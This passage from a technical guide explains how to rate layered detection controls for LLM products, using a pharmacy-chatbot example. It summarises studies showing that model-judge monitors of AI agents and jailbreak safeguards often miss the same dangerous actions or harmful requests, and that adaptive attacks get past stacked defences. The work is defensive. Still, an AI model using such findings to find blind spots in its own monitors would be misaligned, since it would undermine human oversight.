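Yang tested five checks on the proposed actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. Of the 1,119 actions, 560 were dangerous enough that a check should have blocked them. One check was a set of 174 rules that match suspicious patterns in the text of an action. The other four were model judges, language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

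| Pair of checks | Misses alone | Product rule predicts | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The two judges together let through four times as many dangerous actions as the rules and one judge, although their solo miss rates suggested they would be the slightly better pair. The best-control rule would have given an estimate of about 59 missed actions for either pair, which is eight times the actual number for the rules and one judge and twice the actual number for the two judges.

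A likely reason is that the rules match fixed patterns without using a language model, while both judges interpret the text in much the same way. The pharmacy's filter and a model-based grounding check would resemble the pairing of rules with a judge if the filter uses a fixed dose list, and the pairing of two judges if it uses a language model.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

It is hard to compare joint miss rates between stacks whose checks have different solo miss rates. Yang therefore converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers of average quality that would let through the same share of failures. "Average" here means the geometric mean *g* of the solo miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of their product. If *J* is the joint miss rate, the number of layers is:

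*n* = ln *J* / ln *g*

The pharmacy's filter and grounding check miss 20% and 10% alone and 6% together, which gives:

- *g* = √(0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 0.141
- *n* = ln 0.06 / ln 0.141 ≈ 1.44

The two checks together let through 6% of wrong answers. One average layer would let through 14.1%, and two independent ones would let through 2%, so the two checks are about as effective as one and a half average layers.

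The value is lowest when the other check also misses everything that the better check misses. For the pharmacy, the joint miss rate would then be 10%, giving a floor of ln 0.10 / ln 0.141 ≈ 1.18. This floor is above 1 because the grounding check is better than the average of the pair. The value of 1.44 is about a third of the way from the floor to the 2 layers that independent checks would provide.

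Yang's results show the same contrast between rules and judges. Unlike the earlier figures, these count "send to review" as a miss:

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 |

All four judges missed the same 19 dangerous actions, although multiplying their miss rates gives an expected count of less than one. Only two actions got past all five checks, which is too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for the last row runs from 2.14 to 3.81 layers.

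This measure ignores how good the checks are. Two independent checks that each miss half the failures count as 2 layers, but together they still let through a quarter of the failures. The number of layers can help a team choose which checks to combine, but the detection rating should depend on the joint miss rate.

### Better checks that catch nothing new

Improving one check may not improve the whole stack. Yang added a pack of cloud computing rules to the rule set, which reduced its solo miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Under the product rule, any stack containing the rules would then let through a fifth fewer failures. But any three of the judges together already caught every action that the new rules caught, so the pack made no difference in a stack that combined the rules with three judges.

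Yang also measured what other checks would add to a stack of three judges. Depending on which three were in place, the original rules caught between 17 and 28 actions that all three had missed, and a fourth judge caught between 0 and 13. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns caught two or three, although it missed 85.7% of dangerous actions when tested alone. A check's miss rate on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks.

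Not every set of rules will give good protection when added to a model judge. Yang's rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two of the three test collections, but the developers had tuned the rules on one of these collections and added new rules after misses on the other. In the third collection, which covered areas such as cloud access and databases, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. Even if two checks are independent, one that misses half the cases lets through about half of what the other misses.

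The same could happen to the pharmacy's filter if the chain began answering questions about liquid medicines. A list of tablet limits might still catch the same errors as before but have no entry for a dose in millilitres. The filter's 20% miss rate would then not apply to answers about liquid medicines.

### When a check asks for human review

A verdict of "send to review" neither allows nor stops an action, so whether it should count as a catch depends on whether someone is there to review the action. Yang's test had no human reviewer. One judge gave this verdict for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and the other checks each gave it for 2 to 17.

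Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on how this verdict was scored:

| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions this judge misses alone | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Phi between its misses and those of other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Actions it adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
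| Comparisons in which rules and a judge did significantly better than two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, though some are only changes of degree. The most striking change is in the solo miss rate. This judge seems at least seven times as reliable as any of the others if review counts as a catch, but only slightly better than the next best if review counts as a miss.

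The pharmacy chain could face the same problem. Suppose the grounding check blocks 850 of the 900 wrong answers it flags and marks the other 50 "send to the pharmacist". Its miss rate is 10% if those 50 count as catches and 15% if they don't. The pharmacist already reads every draft that passes the automated checks, so the mark doesn't stop a draft by itself. The team should credit the pharmacist, not the check, with any of those 50 answers the pharmacist catches. Crediting both would count the same protection twice.

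A check that returns no verdict also needs a scoring rule. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a set of release tests for retrieval-based assistants that combines fixed checks, rules and a model that judges grounding. Each rule has a setting for whether a timeout blocks the answer or lets it pass, and the results show every timeout. If the pharmacy's filter times out and lets a dangerous draft pass, that is a miss, even if the filter would have recognised the dose given another second.

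### Why the rules may still overlap with the judges

The rules and a judge missed 7 of the same actions, close to the about 8 expected if their misses were independent. This doesn't prove independence. With so few joint misses, the 95% interval for the true joint rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and the upper end is nearly twice the rate expected under independence.

Yang tried to establish independence with a stricter test, which required the odds of a judge missing an action when the rules also missed it to be between half and twice the odds when the rules caught it. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed after correction for multiple tests. Three of the pairs had too little data to pass even if their misses were independent. All four pairs passed a looser test, which required phi to be below 0.30, but so did a pair of judges that clearly tended to fail together. Yang therefore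 rejected the looser test and concluded only that the data showed no detectable overlap.

All three test collections came from the project that produced the rules, so Yang also ran the checks on 558 risky pieces of code from another team. The rules missed 431 of these, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. Pairing the rules with a judge came a little less than halfway from the floor to full independence, while pairing two judges came between a tenth and a fifth of the way. A judge was still better paired with the rules than with another judge, but the rules and the judges clearly missed many of the same cases in this collection.

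Yang's miss rates also changed with the model version. One version of a judge missed 95 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4 of 379 harmless ones. Another version of the same judge missed 21 but raised 76 false alarms. For a different judge, the provider used a different version from the one requested for 50 of 112 batches of cases, and often only the log showed this. The contrast between rules and judges persisted when Yang repeated the test with fixed versions. But a team that relies on a measured miss rate should record the model version and repeat the test when it changes.

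### Three questions about the same stack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, by Alotaibi and Ahmed, reports tests of seven safeguards against harmful requests on two small open language models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2. The safeguards were a guard model (a separate classifier for requests and answers), two text filters, two probes that read the protected model's internal activity, an instruction that encouraged refusal, and a procedure that sent the model several altered copies of a request and followed the majority of its responses.

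Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people mix up three questions about whether safeguards fail together:

| Question | What is the same for each safeguard |
|---|---|
| Can the same harmful request get past both safeguards, possibly in different words? | The request, but not the exact text |
| Do both safeguards miss the same input? | The exact text |
| What gets past the assembled stack? | Nothing, because the safeguards run together and can affect one another |

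The formula for the joint miss rate of two checks applies only to the second question. The pharmacy chain answers that question when it runs its filter and grounding check on the same 1,000 drafts. If it instead gave each check a different set of drafts about the same medicines, it might learn which medicines cause trouble for both checks, but not how many drafts get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their work confused these two questions.

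The researchers found substantial overlap between the safeguards. Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This doesn't necessarily mean that the safeguards have the same weaknesses, because repeated runs on Vicuna with no safeguards had an average phi of 0.62 with one another. Requests that produced harmful answers in one run usually did so in the next.

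No pair of safeguards exceeded this figure by more than 0.026, while comparisons between undefended runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The safeguards failed on many of the same requests, but the experiment couldn't show that this was due to anything they had in common, because some requests were harder to refuse than others.

In the test of identical inputs, two safeguards had a phi of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 inputs and both passed on the unprotected model's answers. A phi of 1 would normally mean that two safeguards had identical weaknesses, but two filters that someone had accidentally switched off would also produce it.

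A high block rate can be misleading too. On Llama 2, one of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 inputs but hardly reduced the number of harmful answers, because almost all of those inputs would have failed to produce one anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison. The pharmacy chain avoids this problem by counting only drafts that contain a wrong dose, so every blocked draft it counts could have harmed a customer.

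### Assembled stacks do worse than their parts suggest

For the third question, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared assembled stacks with estimates based on testing each safeguard separately. For the estimates, they counted a harmful request as successful if it had got past every safeguard in the separate tests, and a harmless request as refused if at least one safeguard had refused it.

| Result | Estimate from separate tests | Assembled stack |
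|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeed, Vicuna with six safeguards | 47% | 57% |
| Harmful requests that succeed, Llama 2 with six safeguards | 1% | 6% |
| Harmless requests refused, Vicuna with seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |

The stacks of six leave out the guard model. With it, so few harmful requests succeeded that the comparison showed little.

These estimates already allow for some overlap, because they come from counting the requests that got past every safeguard rather than from multiplying miss rates. For the six safeguards on Vicuna, multiplying would predict that about 14% of harmful requests succeed, a quarter of the true figure. The best of the six let through 65% alone, so the other five helped only a little. In four other tests with two safeguards, the pair did no better than the stronger safeguard alone.

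Part of the gap for harmful requests may arise because the tests adapted to the stack they were run against. The separate results don't show what an adversary could achieve by looking for weaknesses in the whole stack. More generally, results on fixed inputs don't carry over to an adversary who adapts, which limits their use in the pharmacy's row for lethal doses.

The gap for harmless requests is more relevant to ordinary use, because the tests used the same harmless requests throughout. The assembled stack refused 23 of the 100 requests even though no single safeguard had refused them. One safeguard changed the model's instructions and another changed the requests, and the combination caused these refusals. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398.

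The pharmacy's filter and grounding check would interact less if they only inspected finished drafts, because each would see the same text whether or not the other was present. But if a failed grounding check made the model write a new draft after the filter had inspected the original, the filter would not have checked the new draft's dose against its list. The chain could avoid this by sending each new draft through both checks, but it would have to test that arrangement as a whole.

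False refusals don't belong in the detection rating for wrong doses. They still affect customers who need an answer, so the chain could give them their own row in the FMEA. Otherwise, a set of safeguards that refused almost every question would get an excellent detection rating, and the FMEA wouldn't count the refusals against it.

These results come from 100 harmful requests and two models that are now old. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, and its labels differed in 4.7% of pairs of identical grading requests. This inconsistency is too small to explain the large differences between safeguards, but small differences may not be reliable.

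### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of passages and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A grounding check makes a similar decision about whether a leaflet supports a claim about a dose.

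The judges' majority vote was correct for 72.0% of the pairs, and the best judge alone was correct for 71.8%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, allowing for the difficulty of each pair, the majority would have been correct about 94% of the time.

Kohli uses the average phi between judges to estimate how many independent votes they provide. For *k* judges with an average phi of *φ̄*, the formula is:

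*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ̄*)

Nine judges with an average phi of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this above about 2.6.

A stack of safeguards stops an answer if any one of them objects, but a panel needs a majority to be right, so these votes aren't the same as multiplication-equivalent layers. The number of pairs that every judge got wrong is a better comparison for a stack. All nine failed on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one if they were independent. The best judge alone got 282 wrong, so the other eight would have been useful in a stack that needed only one correct judge. Yang's formula gives about 2.6 layers for these figures.

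The difference also affects whether adding a check can do harm. Removing one of Kohli's judges increased the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, because its votes had often helped a wrong answer win. An extra check that can only withhold drafts adds false alarms, but it can't let more wrong answers through in this way as long as the other checks keep working as before.

When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A pharmacy chain that ran several similar grounding checks shouldn't be nearly certain that a dose is right just because the checks agree.

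Kohli repeated the test with different wording, a different order of options and more random variation in the models' answers, and none of these changes had much effect. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the total to 1.94 votes, because their mistakes became more alike. The number of votes was similar on two other sets of passages and on a test of which of two answers was better. All of these tasks had a short list of possible answers, so the result may differ for checks that search a long draft for errors.

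### Different vendors, similar mistakes

Using checks from different companies did little to reduce overlap in these studies. In Kohli's test, judges from the same company had an average phi of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three pairs with the highest phi all came from different companies. Choosing the best judge from each company left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the original nine judges were worth.

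Yang also added a judge from a third company and found that it overlapped with the existing judges about as much as judges from the same company overlapped with each other. Each pairing of the new judge with an existing one provided only 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers.

These results agree with earlier work on many more models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

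Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the smaller leaderboard this added only about 2 percentage points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about more capable models in separate work that year. A team therefore can't assume that replacing two checks with newer, more accurate ones will make their remaining misses independent.

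Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It doesn't measure how often both were wrong, so it is not a joint miss rate or a value of phi, and the pharmacy chain can't enter it in either formula. It is more directly relevant to a check that works out its own answer and compares it with the draft. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge another's answers, the judge marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself.

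### How much overlap comes from difficulty

The three preprints also estimate how much of the overlap arises because some cases are harder than others, and their estimates are very different.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a request's difficulty by how often it succeeded against the unprotected model. Accounting for difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama 2. A second statistical method put difficulty's share on Vicuna at 83%.

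Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other checks missed it. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the extra joint misses by two judges, depending on which other checks were included and how referrals to review were scored.

Kohli instead measured the difficulty of each passage by how much people disagreed about it. Sorting the passages into three levels of difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Using ten levels explained more, but still left most of it unexplained. The cases that are hard for people evidently aren't always the ones that are hard for language models.

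These percentages measure different things, so a team can't average them or use them as a standard correction. The pharmacy chain can choose a detection rating without knowing the share, because the same 60 answers get past its filter and grounding check whatever the reason. The chain needs to know the reason only when it decides what to change.

### The missing test of grounding checks

We know of no published test of all four safeguards in the pharmacy's stack, and none that measures how often a content filter and a grounding check miss the same answers. A few studies of retrieval-based systems do suggest where to test for overlap.

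*TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines layered defences against corrupted documents in these systems. It warns that layers share a weakness, and don't provide independent protection, when they all base their decisions on the same retrieved documents as a group. One alternative is to produce an answer from each document separately and then combine the answers, which could limit the influence of one bad document. This would help the pharmacy only if the search step also retrieved the current leaflet.

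Retrieved documents can also affect a filter that seems to work well on its own. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compared the verdicts of several filters with and without retrieved documents in their input. The documents changed an average of 10.9% of verdicts on users' requests and 8.4% on models' answers. Most of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A chain that tests its filter on drafts alone, but also supplies the leaflets in daily use, may therefore have the wrong solo miss rate before it considers overlap.

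Detectors may also share a weakness in catching errors that a model repeats. Some detectors ask a model the same question several times and flag answers that vary. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that confidently repeated errors were harder to detect both with this method and with one that tracks how an answer develops within a single run. If the pharmacy assistant misreads a leaflet the same way every time, using both detectors might provide less protection than their separate results suggest.

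There is also some reason to expect a grounding check to complement other detectors. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared several ways of detecting language models' false statements and found that different methods worked best on different tests. Checking against evidence was highly competitive when explicit reference information was available, as it is when the pharmacy assistant retrieves the right leaflet. Such comparisons can help the chain choose which checks to try together, but it still has to run them on the same wrong answers to find the joint miss rate.

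## Human review after automated checks

The pharmacist reads only the drafts that get past both the filter and the grounding check. Of the chain's 1,000 wrong answers, 60 get that far. The pharmacist missed 10% of wrong answers in the solo test, so the team might expect 6 of the 60 to reach customers. The true number is 24:

| Source of the error | Reach the pharmacist | Pharmacist misses | Conditional miss rate |
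|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated leaflet | 56 | 23 | 41% |
| Other causes | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| All | 60 | 24 | 40% |

Human review misses 40% of the failures that the automated checks let through, and this conditional miss rate is the one that matters for the last check in a stack. Review still catches 36 failures a year that the automated checks miss, which is a large benefit when the failure can be fatal.

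### Why the pharmacist misses more

The remaining answers are harder, because 93% of them come from the outdated leaflet, compared with 10% of all wrong answers.

In medical notes, too, some errors are harder to catch than others. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also says that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. If an automated check removed the garbled words first, omissions would make up a larger share of the remaining errors, and the clinician would miss a larger share of those errors.

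The pharmacist also relies on the same leaflet as the grounding check, so an outdated leaflet can lead both to accept a wrong dose. The pharmacist's memory can cause the same problem. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology experiment on "false confirmation", in which an AI recommendation that matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate reinforced it. A pharmacist who learned the old maximum dose could become more confident in it after seeing it in both the draft and the leaflet. Time pressure weakened the effect in the experiment, so giving the pharmacist more time might not help.

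Finally, the pharmacist knows that each draft has passed two checks, and may read it less carefully as a result.

The chain can separate these effects by asking other pharmacists to review the same 60 answers under different conditions. Suppose they miss 24 with the "passed" mark and the stored leaflet, 20 with only the leaflet, and 8 with the leaflet and a current reference book but no mark. The mark accounts for 4 misses and the leaflet for 12. The remaining 8 are slightly more than the 6 that a 10% miss rate predicts, because these answers are harder than average.

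### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the automated aid didn't flag. The pharmacist could make either error by trusting the draft or the checks that passed it.

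One 2025 experiment tested a task similar to the pharmacist's. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited and that 13 to 15 of them didn't deal with the errors adequately. All but one sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

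These results make a 40% miss rate look quite plausible for a qualified reader. But every physician worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show whether they missed the errors because they were hard to spot or because the physicians trusted the drafts.

A randomized trial from the same year does separate the two. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

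Physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Both groups had the same cases, so the difference is explained by the advice rather than by case difficulty. The average includes three cases where both groups received sound advice, so the effect on the other three was probably larger.

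The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below a no-advice baseline.

Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but many experienced reviewers still do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The pharmacist also sees a long run of correct drafts before each wrong one.

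### What the solo test already includes

Raising the pharmacist's 10% miss rate to allow for the bias in these experiments would count the same weakness twice. In the solo test, the pharmacist also read a fluent draft with the wrong dose, so the 10% already includes any tendency to go along with the draft. The only difference in daily use is that the pharmacist knows two automated checks have passed the draft.

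There is less evidence about the effect of that knowledge. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which incorrect prompts from computer-aided detection software made readers miss cancers that they had read correctly without the software. Because the readers judged the same cancers both ways, this result isolates the effect of an automated verdict.

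The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. Telling the pharmacist that a colleague had passed the draft would therefore probably be about as risky as telling them that software had.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did work that matched their jobs, as the pharmacist does.

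*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics. A classifier couldn't reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This suggests that the physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions, but the result doesn't measure how many wrong conclusions they would have caught.

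The "passed" mark could therefore have little effect in the pharmacy. The outdated leaflet is a more certain problem, because even an attentive pharmacist who relies on it will get the wrong answer.

### Displays and procedures that help

Showing reviewers an automated verdict can also improve their work. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numeric rating and a traffic light. The ratings were averaged across three language models from different families.

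The physicians who received the benchmark figure and the case ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Because they received both together, the trial can't show which one helped.

A traffic-light display can help by warning a physician about a doubtful recommendation, but the 60 wrong answers that reach the pharmacist have all received the equivalent of a green light. Knowing whether the display would help with these would require results from cases where the light was green and the recommendation was wrong.

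Reviewers can also decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found this reduces over-reliance. The pharmacist could enter the maximum dose before the draft appears. This removes the influence of both the draft and the mark, but a pharmacist who looks up the dose in the outdated leaflet will still get it wrong.

The effort needed to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people working on an AI-assisted annotation task were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If the pharmacist can approve a draft with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the chain should expect more errors to get through.

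### Estimating dependence with THERP

A team that hasn't measured a reviewer's conditional miss rate can roughly estimate it with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the nuclear industry. THERP estimates how likely someone is to fail at a task when the previous task has failed.

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce. *N* is the probability of failure if the tasks are independent. For the pharmacist, *N* is the solo miss rate of 0.1:

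| Dependence | Formula | Conditional miss rate | Misses among the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 6 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.145 | 9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.23 | 14 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.55 | 33 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 60 |

Yang and Park combine the five formulas into one. If *c* is the conditional miss rate and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, then:

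*c* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*

Low, moderate and high dependence correspond to values of *a* of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. The pharmacist's conditional miss rate of 0.4 gives:

*a* = (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.33

This is between moderate and high dependence.

When there is any dependence, the formulas also limit the credit for a low solo miss rate. A reviewer who misses only one wrong answer in 1,000 when tested alone still has a conditional miss rate of about 5% at low dependence and 50% at high dependence, and improving the solo rate further would barely lower either figure.

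However, the method has weak foundations. An analyst chooses the level by judging how closely the two tasks are related and how close together they happen. According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for the values and recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from tests in which students operated a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, they calculated degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%. The range is very uncertain because each estimate is based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, but it gives little reason to expect the same level of dependence for every pair.

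Swain and Guttmann also wrote THERP for sequences of human actions, but the checks before the pharmacist's review are automated. Later guidance from the US nuclear regulator models dependence as the way the first failure changes the context for the second. The "passed" mark fits this description well, because the pharmacist sees it only when the automated checks have found no problem. The outdated leaflet fits less well, because it was wrong before either check ran.

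If a reviewer reads the same source as the earlier checks and knows their verdict, the team can reasonably assume high dependence until it has its own counts. In the pharmacy's case, assuming high dependence would predict 33 misses and assuming low dependence would predict 9, compared with the actual 24.

### How much of the output gets reviewed

These figures assume that the pharmacist reads every draft that passes the automated checks. If the pharmacist reads only a random share *r* of them, the conditional miss rate for the whole review step becomes:

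1 − *r*(1 − *c*)

If the pharmacist reads one draft in ten and still misses 40% of the wrong answers among them, the overall miss rate is 1 − (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.94. The pharmacist reviews about 6 of the 60 wrong answers and catches 3 or 4 of them.

| Share of drafts reviewed | Wrong answers that reach customers, pharmacist missing 40% | Wrong answers that reach customers, perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|
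| All | 24 | 0 |
| Half | 42 | 30 |
| One in ten | 56 | 54 |

Reviewing a random tenth of the drafts removes at most a tenth of the failures, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Better training would save only about two more customers a year at that level of coverage, so the chain would do better to review more drafts.

The chain could also choose more carefully which drafts the pharmacist reviews. Suppose the pharmacist reviews the tenth of drafts that rely on the oldest leaflets, and these contain 30 of the 60 wrong answers. With the same 40% miss rate, the pharmacist would catch 18 wrong answers instead of about 4. To claim this credit, the chain needs evidence that the selected drafts contain that many of the wrong answers.

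Some products send a draft to a person only if an automated check has flagged it. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, recommends this kind of process for a large accounting and consulting firm. It uses reviewers' time efficiently and lets them restore correct answers that a check has flagged by mistake. But reviewers never see the errors that pass every check. In the pharmacy, all 60 of these errors would reach customers, so the reviewer should get no credit for catching them.

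Under this arrangement, review could let more wrong answers reach customers if reviewers can overrule the checks. The filter and the grounding check together flag 940 of the 1,000 wrong answers. If the pharmacist approved 5% of those, 47 would reach customers in addition to the 60 that nobody reviewed.

### Earning a better miss rate

An independent source of information would help most in the pharmacy's case. If pharmacists had a separate, current reference book and missed only 10% of the 56 answers based on the outdated leaflet, about 7 wrong answers would reach customers instead of 24. A pharmacist may not consult the book for a draft that looks right, so the chain should make it quick to open and measure the miss rate again before claiming the improvement.

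If every draft in the queue has passed both checks, the pharmacist knows the automated verdict even when the "passed" mark is removed. To hide the verdict, the chain would have to mix in some drafts that had failed, and make sure that none of them could reach a customer. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) used such a mixture to evaluate an automated release test. Two people independently judged 60 cases, 40 that the system had passed and 20 that it had failed, without knowing which were which.

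Seeded errors are wrong drafts that the chain places in the pharmacist's normal queue and removes after review. They show how well the pharmacist performs under working conditions, with the usual time pressure and long runs of correct drafts. The seeds have to resemble the errors that get past the filter and the grounding check. If the chain chose them at random from all 1,000 wrong answers, most would be easier to catch, and the measured miss rate would be closer to the solo miss rate.

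The chain also needs enough seeded errors to estimate the miss rate precisely. If the pharmacist missed 24 of 60 seeded errors, the 95% interval for the true miss rate would run from about 29% to 53%. Narrowing that to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 370 seeded errors. Only 60 real errors of this kind arise in a year, so the chain would have to write most of the seeded ones itself, for example by putting the same outdated doses into answers to different questions.

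## Rating the stack from the failures that pass every check

Of the pharmacy chain's 1,000 wrong answers, 24 get past the filter, the grounding check and the pharmacist. This count already accounts for every kind of overlap among the three checks, so the team can base the detection rating on it directly.

A team can get such a count for its own product in seven steps:

1. Write down the failure mode and cause that the row covers, and the inputs to which the rating will apply.
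2. Collect failures of that kind, and have people label them without seeing the checks' verdicts.
3. Run all the row's detection controls on the same failures, in the order in which they act in the product.
4. Count the failures that pass every control, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the joint miss rate.
5. Convert that limit into a rating, using a scale that the team wrote before the test.
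6. Record how many failures each control catches that the others miss.
7. Repeat the test after any change to a model, a policy or the documents.

Yang's test of checks on AI agents is the closest published model because it applied all five checks to the same dangerous actions. Testing a product with a human reviewer requires one more stage.

### Collecting the failures

The chain can't build its test set from errors that its own checks flagged. None of those errors passed every check, so the count of missed errors would be zero even if hundreds of wrong answers were reaching customers. Customer complaints wouldn't work either, because customers see only answers that passed every check, so every error would count as missed.

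A fairer method is to take a random sample of drafts before the filter acts and have pharmacists compare each one with the current leaflet. This is slow. If one draft in 200 contained a wrong dose, the pharmacists would have to read about 200,000 drafts to find 1,000 wrong answers.

The chain can save work by deliberately collecting more of the rarer failures, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose it tests 500 answers from outdated leaflets and 500 wrong answers with other causes. In the full set, 23 of the 100 answers from outdated leaflets get past every check, compared with 1 of the 900 others. At those rates, about 116 of the 1,000 test answers would get through, or 11.6%. But outdated leaflets cause only 10% of wrong answers in daily use, so the chain has to weight the two rates accordingly:

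(0.10 × 0.23) + (0.90 × 0.0011) ≈ 0.024

The labels need checking too. For one of Yang's three collections, a second person labelled all 224 cases without seeing the original labels. The two labels agreed for 193 cases, and the researchers discarded the other 31. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but may remove borderline cases that are hardest for the checks. The pharmacy chain can settle most disagreements by looking up the dose in the current leaflet, so it should have little reason to discard cases.

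Test cases can also reveal the answer. Each of Yang's cases came with a written description, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that hinted at the danger, so Yang hid the descriptions from the model judges. In the pharmacy's test, a file name such as "wrong dose 17" could reveal the error to a model-based grounding check.

### Running the controls in order

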